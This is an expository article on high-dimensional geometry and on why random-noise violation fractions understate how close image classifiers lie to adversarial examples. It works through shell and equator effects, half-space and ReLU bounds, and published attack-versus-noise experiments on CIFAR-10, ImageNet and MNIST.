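# Is the volume of violating inputs a meaningful measure of neural network robustness in high dimensions?

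## Where does the volume of a high-dimensional ball or box lie?

A neural network can be scored by its violation fraction, the share of an input region's volume on which a stated property of its output fails. For an image classifier, the property might be that the label stays the same. The fraction is also the chance that an input drawn uniformly from the region is a violation, meaning that the property fails on it. The region is usually a norm ball, meaning all inputs within a perturbation radius r of some starting input. The ball is round if the radius limits the Euclidean distance, and a box if it limits the largest change to any single coordinate. In hundreds of dimensions, a few kinds of input make up nearly all of the volume of either shape, and they are not the kinds that a drawing of a circle or a square suggests.

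This section uses the image sizes of two datasets as examples. MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image consists of d = 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072.

### Near the surface

Shrink a region towards its centre by a factor of 1 − t. A line segment keeps a share 1 − t of its length, a flat shape keeps (1 − t)² of its area, and a region in d dimensions keeps (1 − t)^d of its volume. The shrunken copy of a ball or box of radius r is just the ball or box of radius (1 − t)r. This gives the shell formula:

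share of the volume within (1 − t)r of the centre = (1 − t)^d

The effect is mild in three dimensions. In the lecture slides *compsci 514*, Musco (2020) builds a large cube from 10 × 10 × 10 small ones and finds that 488 of the 1,000 are on the outside. The other 512 form an inner cube 8 small cubes wide, which holds 0.8³ = 0.512 of the volume. In 784 dimensions, an inner cube of the same proportions would hold about one part in 10^76 of the volume.

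A much thinner shell, with t = 0.01, still holds almost all the volume. The ball inside it, with 99% of the radius, holds about 4 parts in 10,000 of the volume at MNIST size and about 4 parts in 10^14 at CIFAR-10 size. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a shell of thickness s·r/d leaves out roughly e^(−s) of the volume. A shell r/d thick therefore holds about 63% of the volume, and one five times as thick holds more than 99%.

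Estimating a violation fraction by uniform sampling at radius r therefore tests almost only perturbations of size close to r. Out of 10,000 samples at MNIST size, about four will be smaller than 0.99r. At CIFAR-10 size, expecting even one would require about 26 trillion samples. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that if n points are sampled from a round ball in d dimensions, then with probability at least 1 − 1/n, they all lie farther from the center than 1 − 2 ln(n)/d of the radius. For 10,000 points at CIFAR-10 size, that is 99.4% of the radius. At MNIST size, even if a network failed on every perturbation smaller than 0.99r, those failures would add only 0.0004 to the violation fraction at r.

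"Size" here means size in the norm that defines the region, which for a box is the largest change to any pixel. A uniform sample from a box changes each pixel independently by an amount between −r and r, so pixels move by r/2 on average, but the largest change is typically close to r. Each pixel has a 1% chance of moving by more than 0.99r, so the chance that none of the 784 does is 0.99^784, which is the shell formula again. In a typical sample, most pixels change moderately and about eight (31 at CIFAR-10 size) move by more than 0.99r.

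### Outside the inscribed ball, far from the corners

The ball and the box have behaved alike so far, but in high dimensions their volumes differ greatly when the ball is placed inside the box. The box [−1, 1]^d has sides of length 2 and volume 2^d. The largest ball that fits inside it has radius 1 and volume π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to non-integers. For even d, the denominator is (d/2)!.

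A disc inscribed in a square fills 79% of it, and a ball inscribed in a cube fills 52%. At d = 10, the unit ball has volume π⁵/120, or about 2.55, and the cube around it has volume 1,024, so the ball fills 0.25% of the cube. For d = 100, the appendix to *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization* (2020) gives the ball's volume as about 2.4 × 10^−40, which is 2 × 10^−70 of the cube's volume of 2^100. At MNIST's 784 dimensions the share is below 10^−889, so uniform sampling from the box will in practice never produce a point in the inscribed ball.

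Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies far from its centre, but the common claim that it lies "in the corners" is wrong on any ordinary reading of "corner". Bandeira and colleagues state that claim as a fact, and slides for a spring 2020 course at UMass Amherst contain the same line. The proof in *Mathematics of Data Science* uses a cube of side 1 and shows that hardly any volume lies within about 0.24√d of the centre. The corners of that cube are 0.5√d from the centre, so the proof shows only that almost all the volume is at least nearly half as far from the centre as the corners are. In the fall 2020 version of the UMass course, Musco says more carefully that almost all the volume lies far from the origin, well outside the unit ball.

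Each coordinate of a random point in [−1, 1]^d is uniform between −1 and 1, so its square averages 1/3. The squared distance from the centre is the sum of d such squares, so it averages d/3, and the typical distance is √(d/3). A corner has every coordinate equal to 1 or −1, so it is √d from the centre.

The distance from the same random point to the nearest corner of the box has the same distribution as its distance to the centre. In each coordinate, the gap to the corner is 1 − |x|, and because |x| is uniform between 0 and 1, so is 1 − |x|. Both distances are therefore typically √(d/3).

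| In the box [−1, 1]^d | d = 784 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre to any corner | 28.0 | 55.4 |
| Typical point to the centre | 16.2 | 32.0 |
| Typical point to its nearest corner | 16.2 | 32.0 |
| Typical point to its nearest face | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Faces within 0.01 of a typical point | about 8 | about 31 |

As the last two rows show, a point can be near the surface and far from the corners at once. A point is near a face if just one coordinate is extreme, but near a corner only if all of them are. With hundreds of coordinates, a random point almost always has a few extreme ones. Wegner places a cube of side ε in every corner, and together these cubes hold a share ε^d of the box. Even with ε = 0.9, when each cube reaches nine tenths of the way to the centre along every coordinate, all 2^784 of them together hold only about one part in 10^36 of the box at MNIST size.

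Wegner's summary that the volume sits near the middle of the faces is also imprecise. The middle of a face is 1 unit from the centre of the box, and all but one of its coordinates are zero. A typical point at MNIST size lies close to a face but about 16 units from that face's middle.

The "corners" claim is true if "corner" means any part of the box outside the inscribed ball. In a square, this region consists of four separate pieces at the corners. In a three-dimensional cube, the pieces join along the edges. In 784 dimensions, the region is practically the entire box, so knowing that a sample lies in it doesn't help locate the sample.

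### Almost at right angles to any given direction

How far does a random perturbation move along a direction fixed before sampling, such as a change to a single pixel or a pattern of brightening and darkening across the whole image?

In a ball of radius 1, a random point typically has a component of size about 1/√d along any direction chosen in advance. The point's d squared coordinates add up to its squared length, which is at most 1. By symmetry, each squared coordinate has the same average, so that average is at most 1/d (the exact value is 1/(d + 2)). The same is true along any other fixed direction, because rotating the ball leaves it unchanged. The typical component is therefore roughly 0.036 at MNIST size and 0.018 at CIFAR-10 size, although the ball extends to 1 in every direction.

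Much larger components are rare. Wegner shows that the share of the ball whose component along a given direction exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2/(ε√(d−1)) · e^(−ε²(d−1)/2). With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is less than one part in 10 million. A random perturbation therefore almost never reaches even a tenth of the radius in that direction, which is why violating inputs can lie close to an input and still fill almost none of the ball around it.

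Textbooks often say that, for any choice of north pole, nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the corresponding equator. Musco asks students how that can be true when nearly all of the ball also lies close to its surface. Both can be true because a point's length can be spread over many coordinates. In 784 dimensions, a point with coordinates of about 1/28 each has a squared length of about 784 × 1/784 = 1, which puts it near the surface of the unit ball, even though it is only about 1/28 from the center along each axis.

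By the same calculation, two random points lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. If we take the direction of one point as fixed, the component of the other along it is about 1/√d. For points at distance 1 from the centre, this component is the cosine of the angle between them. When d = 784, the cosine is about 1/28, so the angle is within about two degrees of a right angle. At CIFAR-10 size, it is within about one degree. Two such points are therefore about √2 apart.

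Random points on a high-dimensional sphere tend to be far apart. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. Among the roughly 50 million pairs, the closest two points were still 1.25 apart, an angle of about 77 degrees.

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones when d is large. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, quote a bound on how many random vectors one can draw before some pair departs noticeably from a right angle, and this number grows exponentially with the dimension. For d = 3,072, the bound implies that about 18 trillion random vectors have at least an even chance of all being within about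 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another (a cosine of up to 0.2).

In the box [−1, 1]^d, the typical component of a random point along any fixed unit direction is √(1/3), or about 0.58, regardless of dimension. This is again a factor of 1/√d smaller than the typical length √(d/3), so random points of a box are also nearly perpendicular to one another. How large the component is relative to the extent of the box depends on the direction. Along a single pixel, the box ends at 1 and half of all samples get more than halfway there, so there is no equator effect. The effect is very strong for patterns that involve all the pixels. Along the diagonal to a corner, for example, the box ends at √d, which is 28 at MNIST size, and a typical sample covers about 2% of that distance.

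### Concentration of measure

The length of a random point, its component along a fixed direction and its distance from another point could each vary a great deal in principle, but in these calculations each hardly varies at all. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that a quantity that changes only gradually as the input moves takes nearly the same value on almost all of the volume.

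Random points in the box have similar lengths because the squared length is a sum of independent terms, one for each pixel, and the average of many such terms is usually close to its expected value. *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (2024) connects this to the law of large numbers. At MNIST size, lengths in [−1, 1]^d average about 16.2 with a standard deviation of only 0.26. At CIFAR-10 size, the average doubles while the standard deviation stays the same.

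The coordinates of a point in a round ball, or in most other regions, are not independent, so it was long unclear how widely the pattern holds. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 was that it holds for every convex region, meaning every region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (Song and Zhang, 2026) and *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, 2026) both proved it in October 2026. An equivalent form of the conjecture bounds probabilities. It applies to any convex region rescaled so that its points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and to any quantity that changes by at most one unit when the input moves by one unit. The chance that the quantity differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−ct), where the constant c is the same for all convex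 regions in all dimensions.

The theorem does not give a value for c, but numerical bounds are available for the length. Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that after the rescaling almost every point lies at a distance close to √d from the centre, with a spread that does not grow with d. Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, then found the best possible constant. Their bound implies that the standard deviation of the length is below 2 for every convex region, while the typical length is 28 or 55 at the two image sizes. The worst case is the simplex, which generalizes the triangle and the tetrahedron to higher dimensions.

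The shell formula also holds for any other region that contains the straight line from its centre to each of its points, as Wegner points out. Length concentrates in convex regions, but only after the rescaling that gives them equal spread in all directions. A ball or a box already has equal spread, so it needs no rescaling. If one input's range is a thousand times wider than the others', the length of a random point before rescaling is essentially the size of that one input, and it varies freely.

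How far a typical point is from the center, relative to the farthest point, depends only on the region's shape. A typical point is nearly all the way to the surface in a ball, 58% of the way to a corner in a box, and under 4% of the way to a vertex in a regular 784-dimensional simplex.

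## How can violations be easy to reach yet fill almost no volume?

An example is a box in which each of d inputs lies between 0 and 1, with the property that the average of the inputs is at most 0.9. At the centre, every input is 0.5, and raising each one by slightly more than 0.4 breaks the property, whether there are ten inputs or ten thousand. But the share of the box where the property fails shrinks as d grows, from 10% for one input to 2% for two.

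With ten inputs, each can be written as 1 minus a shortfall. The average exceeds 0.9 exactly when the ten shortfalls add up to less than 1. The set of ten non-negative numbers with a sum below 1 has volume 1/10!, so the violation fraction is about 3 in 10 million.

For MNIST's 784 inputs, the violation fraction is below 10^−443. This follows from a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on the chance that a sum of independent terms lands far from its mean. The bound uses the product of e^(10(x − 0.9)) over all inputs x. This product exceeds 1 whenever the average input exceeds 0.9, so the chance of a violation is at most the product's expected value. Because the inputs are independent, we can find that value by raising the expected value of one factor to the power d. One factor averages just under e/10, or about 0.272, so the violation fraction is below 0.272^d. At d = 10, this bound is about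 eight times the exact value.

The usual normal approximation greatly overestimates the probability that the average of the inputs exceeds 0.9. At d = 784, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0103, so 0.9 is almost 39 standard deviations above the mean. The area under a normal curve beyond that point is about 10^−329, more than 10^114 times the true value of about 10^−443. Even with ten inputs, the normal estimate is about 20 times too large. Under the central limit theorem, sums of many independent terms approach a normal curve, but the theorem limits only the absolute error. An error of 0.001 is negligible near the middle of the curve but enormous compared with 10^−443. One obvious source of error in this example is that the normal curve gives some probability to averages above 1, which are impossible. For inputs with heavier tails, the normal estimate can be far too small.

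### A linear classifier in a box

The average is a simple case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses a label based on whether the total is positive. Suppose all d weights have the same size w, with any mixture of signs, and each input may change by up to r.

The worst-case perturbation moves every input by the full r, upwards or downwards according to the sign of its weight. Every contribution then pushes the total the same way, and the total moves by d·w·r. Uniform noise moves each input by a random amount between −r and r, which has variance r²/3. Most of these contributions cancel. Variances of independent terms add, so the total has a standard deviation of w·r·√(d/3). Dividing one by the other gives

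worst-case movement / standard deviation under uniform noise = √(3d)

This ratio is about 48 at MNIST size and 96 at CIFAR-10 size. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet photographs, d is 150,528 and the ratio is 672.

Suppose the input lies so close to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, that moving every coordinate the right way by a tenth of the box radius causes a violation. Random noise must then move the total by √(3d)/10 standard deviations, which is 4.8 at MNIST size, 9.6 at CIFAR-10 size and 67 at ImageNet size. The normal curve gives a violation fraction of about 6 in 10^7 at MNIST size and about 4 in 10^22 at CIFAR-10 size. The approximation is accurate enough this close to the centre of the box, though the CIFAR-10 figure is about 15% too high. At ImageNet size, a Chernoff bound puts the fraction below 10^−980.

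The gap depends on how many input coordinates the classifier uses, rather than how many it receives. A classifier with a single non-zero weight has a ratio of √3 in any dimension. If a tenth of the radius is enough to cause a violation, violations fill 45% of the volume. With ten equal weights and zeros elsewhere, the ratio is 5.5. In general, the ratio is √3 times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It reaches √(3d) only when all d weights are equal in magnitude.

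### The same gap for Euclidean noise

When distance is Euclidean, the sizes of the individual weights no longer matter. The nearest violation lies at right angles to the boundary, and a random perturbation of length r typically moves only about r/√d in that direction. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a version of this for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They compared the distance to the nearest violation with the largest length that random perturbations can have while flipping the label with probability at most ε, averaging each over the data. For any fixed ε between 0 and 1/12, the ratio of the second distance to the first lies between √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε).

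At ε = 1%, these limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The actual value is close to 0.43√d, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, and 1/2.33 is 0.43. If ε is zero, no violating direction is allowed, so the two distances are equal.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small images that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. They brightened every pixel very slightly in the images with vertical lines and darkened every pixel by the same amount in the others. A classifier that only sums the pixels labels every image correctly, but its output depends on this faint difference in brightness and not on the line's direction. In 50-by-50-pixel images, changing each pixel by 0.002 is enough to reach the boundary. The classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as long as that change.

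They also trained classifiers to separate real handwritten fours from fives in MNIST, with each image scaled to length 1. For a linear support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, the average distance to the nearest violation they could find was 0.08. Random perturbations could be 0.97 long, almost as long as the image, before more than 1% of them changed the label. The average distance from a digit to the closest example of the other digit was only 0.72. The ratio of 0.97 to 0.08 is about 12, which matches 0.43√784. Classifiers with curved boundaries, built from second- and third-degree polynomials, were more robust to both kinds of perturbation, but their ratios were similar, about 11 and 10.

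### The volume beyond a flat boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bounded the violation fraction itself. Their first theorem uses the half-space model, which treats the decision boundary near an input as a flat plane. If the plane is at distance a from the input and perturbations come uniformly from a round ball of radius r around it, then

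violation fraction ≤ ½ (1 − a²/r²)^(d/2)

A short geometric argument gives the same bound. The violating part of the ball is the cap that the plane cuts off. By Pythagoras, the plane cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(r² − a²). The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball that has this radius and the same centre as the disc. Half of the smaller ball has ½(√(r² − a²)/r)^d times the volume of the large one, so the cap takes up at most this fraction of the large ball.

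For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, violations fill at most 10^−192 of a ball whose radius is twice the distance to the nearest violation. The limit rises to 3 × 10^−28 at five times that distance and to 1 in 10 million at ten times. The exact fraction is close to the area under a normal curve beyond a√d/r standard deviations, where a is the distance to the nearest violation, d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10) and r is the ball's radius. Random noise must therefore be about 55 times as long as the shortest attack, meaning a perturbation chosen to change the label, before it changes the label one time in six.

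The violation is comparatively easy to find by calculation. For a linear classifier, Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, points straight at the boundary. A single gradient computation therefore finds a direction that random sampling would almost never hit.

Sutton and colleagues show that data need not be unusual to lie this close to the boundary. In their example, two classes of points fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 0.1 apart. The balls share more than 90% of their volume in three dimensions but less than 1% when d = 3,072, where a flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies at least 98.9% of points correctly. Because of the equator effect, nearly all of each ball lies close to its equator, so a typical point is about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. High accuracy, closeness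 to the boundary and resistance to moderate random noise all follow from this geometry. So does the known tendency of a perturbation computed for one input to work on others of the same class, because the most damaging direction is the same for all of them when the boundary is flat.

### Attacks and random noise on trained networks

Sutton and colleagues then measured the gap on image networks. They trained a separate convolutional network to distinguish each of the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. They attacked each correctly classified image by computing the gradient once and trying 256 evenly spaced step lengths in that direction, up to a Euclidean length of 5 with pixel values from 0 to 1. They recorded the shortest step that changed the network's label.

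For each image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a round ball. They scaled the ball to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of that image's attack and counted the image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label. They repeated this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on German traffic signs.

The attack worked on about 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, 77% of the traffic signs and 53% of the clothing images. The table gives the share of those images on which at least one random perturbation worked. All these figures are medians over class pairs. The last column is the half-space bound multiplied by 2,000, the highest share that a flat boundary would allow for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

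| Radius of the noise | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Fashion-MNIST | Limit for a flat boundary, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × attack length | 0.17% | 0.36% | 0.09% | 10^−187 % |
| 5 × attack length | 2.57% | 5.1% | 13.35% | 6 × 10^−23 % |
| 10 × attack length | 40.57% | 36.07% | 57.43% | 0.02% |

These percentages are shares of images, and the violation fraction around any one image is usually much smaller. At ten times the attack length, 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations (about 4%) changed the label of one cat image, and four of 2,000 (0.2%) changed the label of one aeroplane image. These perturbations were severe. The cat's attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.19, while a typical random perturbation at ten times its length changed pixel values by 0.28 on average and pushed some far outside the valid range.

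For ImageNet, Sutton and colleagues tested two existing 1,000-class networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 validation images. The attack worked on 94.2% of the images for ResNet50 and 97.07% for VGG19. With noise at ten times the attack length, at least one random perturbation worked on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the attacked images, and at shorter lengths almost none did. These rates are lower than CIFAR-10's 40%, as the theory predicts for 49 times as many input dimensions, although the networks and the task also differ.

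Sutton and colleagues also added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images for nine of the class pairs. Their strongest uniform noise, which changed each pixel value by up to 1, lowered test accuracy from 85–98% to 75–92%. The attack still succeeded on 62–99% of correctly classified test images. Random noise almost never produces the violations that an attack finds, so training on noisy images gives a network few chances to learn to avoid them.

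### Why noise succeeded more often than the bound allows

Random noise is much weaker than the attack in all these experiments, but it succeeds far more often than the half-space bound allows. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as the attack succeeds about 2,000 times as often as the bound allows. At shorter lengths, the discrepancy is vastly larger.

One possible reason is that the attacks were longer than necessary. The bound depends on the true distance to the boundary, but a single gradient step gives only an upper limit on that distance, as Sutton and colleagues note. For 0.26% of the attacked test images in the bird-and-cat pair, about four images, random noise no longer than the attack changed the label, so the attack had not found the nearest violation. The spacing of the step lengths may be enough to explain this, because the shortest step tried was about 0.02, and even an image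 almost on the boundary gets that recorded attack length.

The 40% result would follow if two attacks in five were at least 1.6 times as long as necessary. With a flat boundary in CIFAR-10's input dimension, 2,000 noise samples have an even chance of including a violation when the distance to the boundary is about 6% of the noise radius. If the noise radius is ten times the attack length, that distance is 0.6 times the attack length. Similarly, the 2.57% result would require about one attack in 40 to be more than three times as long as necessary, and the 0.17% result would require one in 600 to be eight times as long. Errors of this size are plausible for an attack that computes its direction once and never corrects it. The ImageNet result is harder to explain this way, because one attack in 40 on ResNet50 would have to be 11 times as long as necessary. However, with 1,000 classes, noise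 also has many more boundaries to cross.

The other possible reason is that the boundaries are not flat. A boundary that curves around the image puts more of the ball on the violating side than a plane at the same distance would, and one that curves away puts less. Random noise spreads almost evenly over all directions, so its effect depends on the curvature averaged over them. If this average is c, positive when the boundary curves towards the image, then the boundary is effectively closer by about ½cr² for noise of length r.

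*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured this average for CIFAR-10 networks, at boundary points near 50 test images. It tended to be negative in normally trained networks, so their boundaries mostly curve away from the images. This would make random successes rarer than a plane predicts, which is the opposite of what needs explaining. Training on attacked images (adversarial training) made the boundaries flatter, so the half-space model should suit those networks better.

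A second measurement by Paiton and colleagues suggests the opposite. They searched for the shortest attack on an image, then for the shortest attack at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. If the boundary were a single plane, only one such attack would exist, because every direction at right angles to the shortest path runs parallel to the plane. In the trained networks, however, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and it was usually similar in directions between these 50.

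How much this helps random noise depends on the shape of the boundary. If the violations lay behind 50 separate flat planes, each at least as far away as the nearest violation, the violation fraction could be at most 50 times that for a single plane, which is too little to explain the 40% result. A continuous boundary surrounding the image in those 50 dimensions would have a much larger effect. Random noise at ten times the nearest-violation distance has a component of about 1.3 times that distance within any fixed 50 of 3,072 dimensions, so it would regularly cross such a boundary if it were only slightly farther away than the nearest violation. The measurements don't show whether the boundary has this shape, because they concern boundary points near the image, while the noise also changes the other 3,022 dimensions greatly. In normally trained networks, up to 60% of the sampled directions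 also had no boundary point within the valid range of pixel values.

Overlong attacks are therefore the simpler explanation for CIFAR-10, and some certainly occurred. But the pattern across class pairs suggests that the shape of the boundary far from the image also matters. For birds and cats, the average attack on test images had length 0.37, and noise at ten times the attack length worked on 7% of the attacked images. For aeroplanes and cars, the average length was 1.25, and the noise worked on 41%. That noise changes a typical pixel value by almost a quarter of its full range, and there is little reason to expect a flat approximation of the boundary, fitted near the original image, to be accurate that far away. Repeating the experiment with an attack that corrects its direction at every step would show how much of the discrepancy comes from the attack.

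### A bound without a flat boundary

In *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, Kůrková (2026) proved a bound for deep ReLU networks that does not assume a flat decision boundary. Each ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network divides the input space into convex regions with flat faces and gives every input in a region the same label. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units n, but no region has more than n faces.

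To change the label, a perturbation must leave the region that contains the input, so it must cross the plane of at least one face. For a random perturbation of length r, the chance of crossing a plane at distance a is at most e^(−a²d/(2r²)). Adding up the chances for all the faces gives

chance that the label changes ≤ n · e^(−a²d/(2r²))

where a is now the distance to the nearest face of any region. The arrangement of units in layers makes no difference. If the number of units grows only as a power of d, and a/r stays fixed, the bound still falls exponentially as d grows.

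The weak point is the distance a to the nearest face. The decision boundary is made of faces, but most faces only mark where a unit switches on or off while the label stays the same. With thousands of units, the nearest face is likely to be far closer than the nearest violation. For a network with 10,000 units and 3,072 inputs, the bound is informative only if every face is at least 8% of the noise radius away, and a guarantee of 99.9% needs about 10%. In a trained network, this may well hold for few inputs at interesting noise levels. The theorem shows that curved boundaries and great depth do not by themselves remove the gap, but it gives little idea of a particular network's violation fraction. Kůrková also states that the argument does not extend to convolutional networks, the type that Sutton and colleagues trained.

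Szegedy and colleagues conjectured in 2014 that adversarial examples, slightly changed inputs on which a network errs, have extremely low probability yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. Kůrková's bound supports the low probability, but the density claim is false for these networks, because every input not exactly on a face has a ball around it in which the label never changes.

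### When the gap disappears

The bound is weak for inputs very close to a face. Kůrková says the benefit of high dimension is lost at a distance of order 1/d, but the formula implies r/√d, where r is the noise radius, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of units. The half-space model gives the same scale because its violation fraction depends on a√d/r, where a is the distance to the nearest violation. If a shrinks in proportion to 1/√d while r stays fixed, the fraction no longer falls as the dimension grows.

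Sutton and colleagues constructed a case where this happens by cutting a ball of radius 1 in half and giving each half a different label, with the flat cut as the decision boundary. By the same equator effect, typical points move closer to the boundary as d grows, at the same rate as the part of random noise directed toward the boundary shrinks. They proved that the chance of a label change then stays above a fixed positive value in every dimension. For noise of radius 1, it approaches one in four. Pulling the two halves apart to leave a gap of fixed width makes the chance fall exponentially with d again. Random tests therefore rarely find the remaining violations because the safety margin stays the same size as d grows.

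Real images do not seem to behave like the two halves of the ball. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same photographs at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and attacked them with a method that recomputes the gradient at every step. They report that attacks become easier as resolution rises, because the mean squared change per pixel value falls. For a fixed noise radius, however, the half-space model depends on the attack's total Euclidean length, whose square is the mean squared change multiplied by the number of pixel values.

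The number of input dimensions rises 39-fold between the lowest and highest resolutions. Across resolutions, the mean squared change needed to attack 90% of the images varied by at most a factor of 31 for each of the 16 combinations of network and defence tested on pictures of vegetable seeds. Since the squared length of a change is its mean square multiplied by the number of dimensions, the length needed was always greater at the highest resolution than at the lowest. To match the two halves of the ball, it would have had to fall to about a sixth of its value at the lowest resolution.

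## How much does the fraction depend on the radius and shape of the ball?

The table below describes one network and one CIFAR-10-sized image (d = 3,072). The nearest violation is 1 unit away, behind a flat decision boundary. Only the radius of the round ball around the image changes. The second column gives the half-space bound of Sutton and colleagues, and the third gives the exact fraction.

| Radius | Upper bound | Exact violation fraction | Random samples per violation |
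|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^−192 | 1.5 × 10^−194 | 6 × 10^193 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^−28 | 2 × 10^−29 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 10 | 10^−7 | 1.4 × 10^−8 | 70 million |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.28% | 360 |
| 50 | 27% | 13% | 7 or 8 |

The fraction is zero up to radius 1 and approaches one half as the ball grows, so the choice of radius can produce any fraction in between. Increasing the radius from about 8.7 to about 24, less than threefold, raises the fraction from one violation in 10 billion samples, which sounds negligible, to one in 100, which sounds alarming.

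The radius also determines how different two networks appear. Suppose a second network's boundary is 20% farther away, at distance 1.2. The first network's violation fraction is about 1,100 times the second's in a ball of radius 10, but about 1.5 times the second's in a ball of radius 50.

The fraction at one radius also does not determine the fraction at another, because nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to its surface. If a network failed everywhere in a box of radius 0.06 around an MNIST image and nowhere else, its violation fraction would be 1 in that box but only 3 × 10^−53 in a box of radius 0.07. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but only measurements at several radii can rule it out.

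That fraction is tiny because raising the radius from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the box's volume by (7/6)^784, or about 3 × 10^52. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out this growth for the same two radii. Absolute volumes are therefore useless for comparing results across radii. If a verification tool proves all of the smaller box safe but only three quarters of the larger one, the safe volume it finds is still about 2 × 10^52 times as large for the larger box.

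### Balls of other shapes

Round balls and boxes belong to a family of shapes, one for each p-norm. The p-norm of a perturbation is calculated by raising the absolute change in each coordinate of the input to the power p, adding the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length, which gives the round ball. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change, which gives the box. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, which gives a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, with corners on the axes.

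Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the earlier result for Euclidean noise to the whole family. They fix a small violation fraction ε and ask how large the ball must be before a share ε of it changes the label. They then divide this critical radius by the nearest-violation distance, measured in the same norm. For a linear classifier with weights w, their Theorem 1 states that

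critical radius / nearest-violation distance ≈ constant × d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_p′ / ‖w‖_2

Here ‖w‖_2 is the Euclidean length of the weights, and ‖w‖_p′ is their p′-norm, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. So p′ is 2 when p is 2, and 1 when p is infinity. More exactly, the ratio lies between two multiples of the factor on the right. The multipliers depend on ε but not on the image, the weights or the dimension, and the theorem holds for every ε below a fixed threshold.

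The factor is the radius at which random noise typically reaches the boundary, divided by the distance to the nearest violation. To reach the boundary, a perturbation must change the classifier's weighted sum by some amount m. The most damaging perturbation of norm 1 changes the sum by ‖w‖_p′, so the nearest violation is at distance m/‖w‖_p′. A random point in a ball of radius 1 typically changes the sum by only about ‖w‖_2/d^(1/p), so random noise needs a radius of about m·d^(1/p)/‖w‖_2.

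For a round ball the factor is √d, whatever the weights. For the other shapes it depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights over the inputs. These are the values at MNIST size:

| Weights | Box | Round ball | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input only | 1 | 28 | 784 |
| Random direction | 22 | 28 | 102 |
| All equal | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The middle row uses limits that Franceschi and colleagues derived for weights pointing in a random direction. For each p above 1, the factor is then a constant times √d, and the constant is 0.80 for the box and 1 for the round ball. For p = 1, the diamond, the factor grows slightly faster, like √(2d ln d), because the smallest successful attack in that norm changes only the pixel with the largest weight, and the largest of many random weights grows slowly with their number.

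### A classifier that uses one input

The top left entry of the table is an important exception. In a box, inputs that the classifier ignores do not affect the violation fraction, so high dimension alone does not make the fraction uninformative. If the label depends on one pixel, a box with a radius 3% larger than the distance to the nearest violation contains 1.5% violations, however many pixels the image has. For a classifier that uses k inputs equally and ignores the rest, the factor is √k.

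In a round (L2) ball, the pixels that the classifier ignores affect the fraction, because all pixels share one limit on the perturbation's total length. Nearly all of a random perturbation's length falls on those ignored pixels. The effect is stronger in a diamond (L1 ball). The diamond extends a full radius along each pixel's axis, but a typical sample moves each pixel by only about 1/d of the radius, where d is the number of pixels.

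### Tests on trained networks

Franceschi and colleagues first tested the theory on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST. For each of several values of p, they took 1,000 test images and searched for the radius at which 1.5% of random samples changed the label. They combined the theorem with the limits for random weights into a formula with a single constant. With the constant set to 0.72, the formula closely fitted the measurements for all the shapes.

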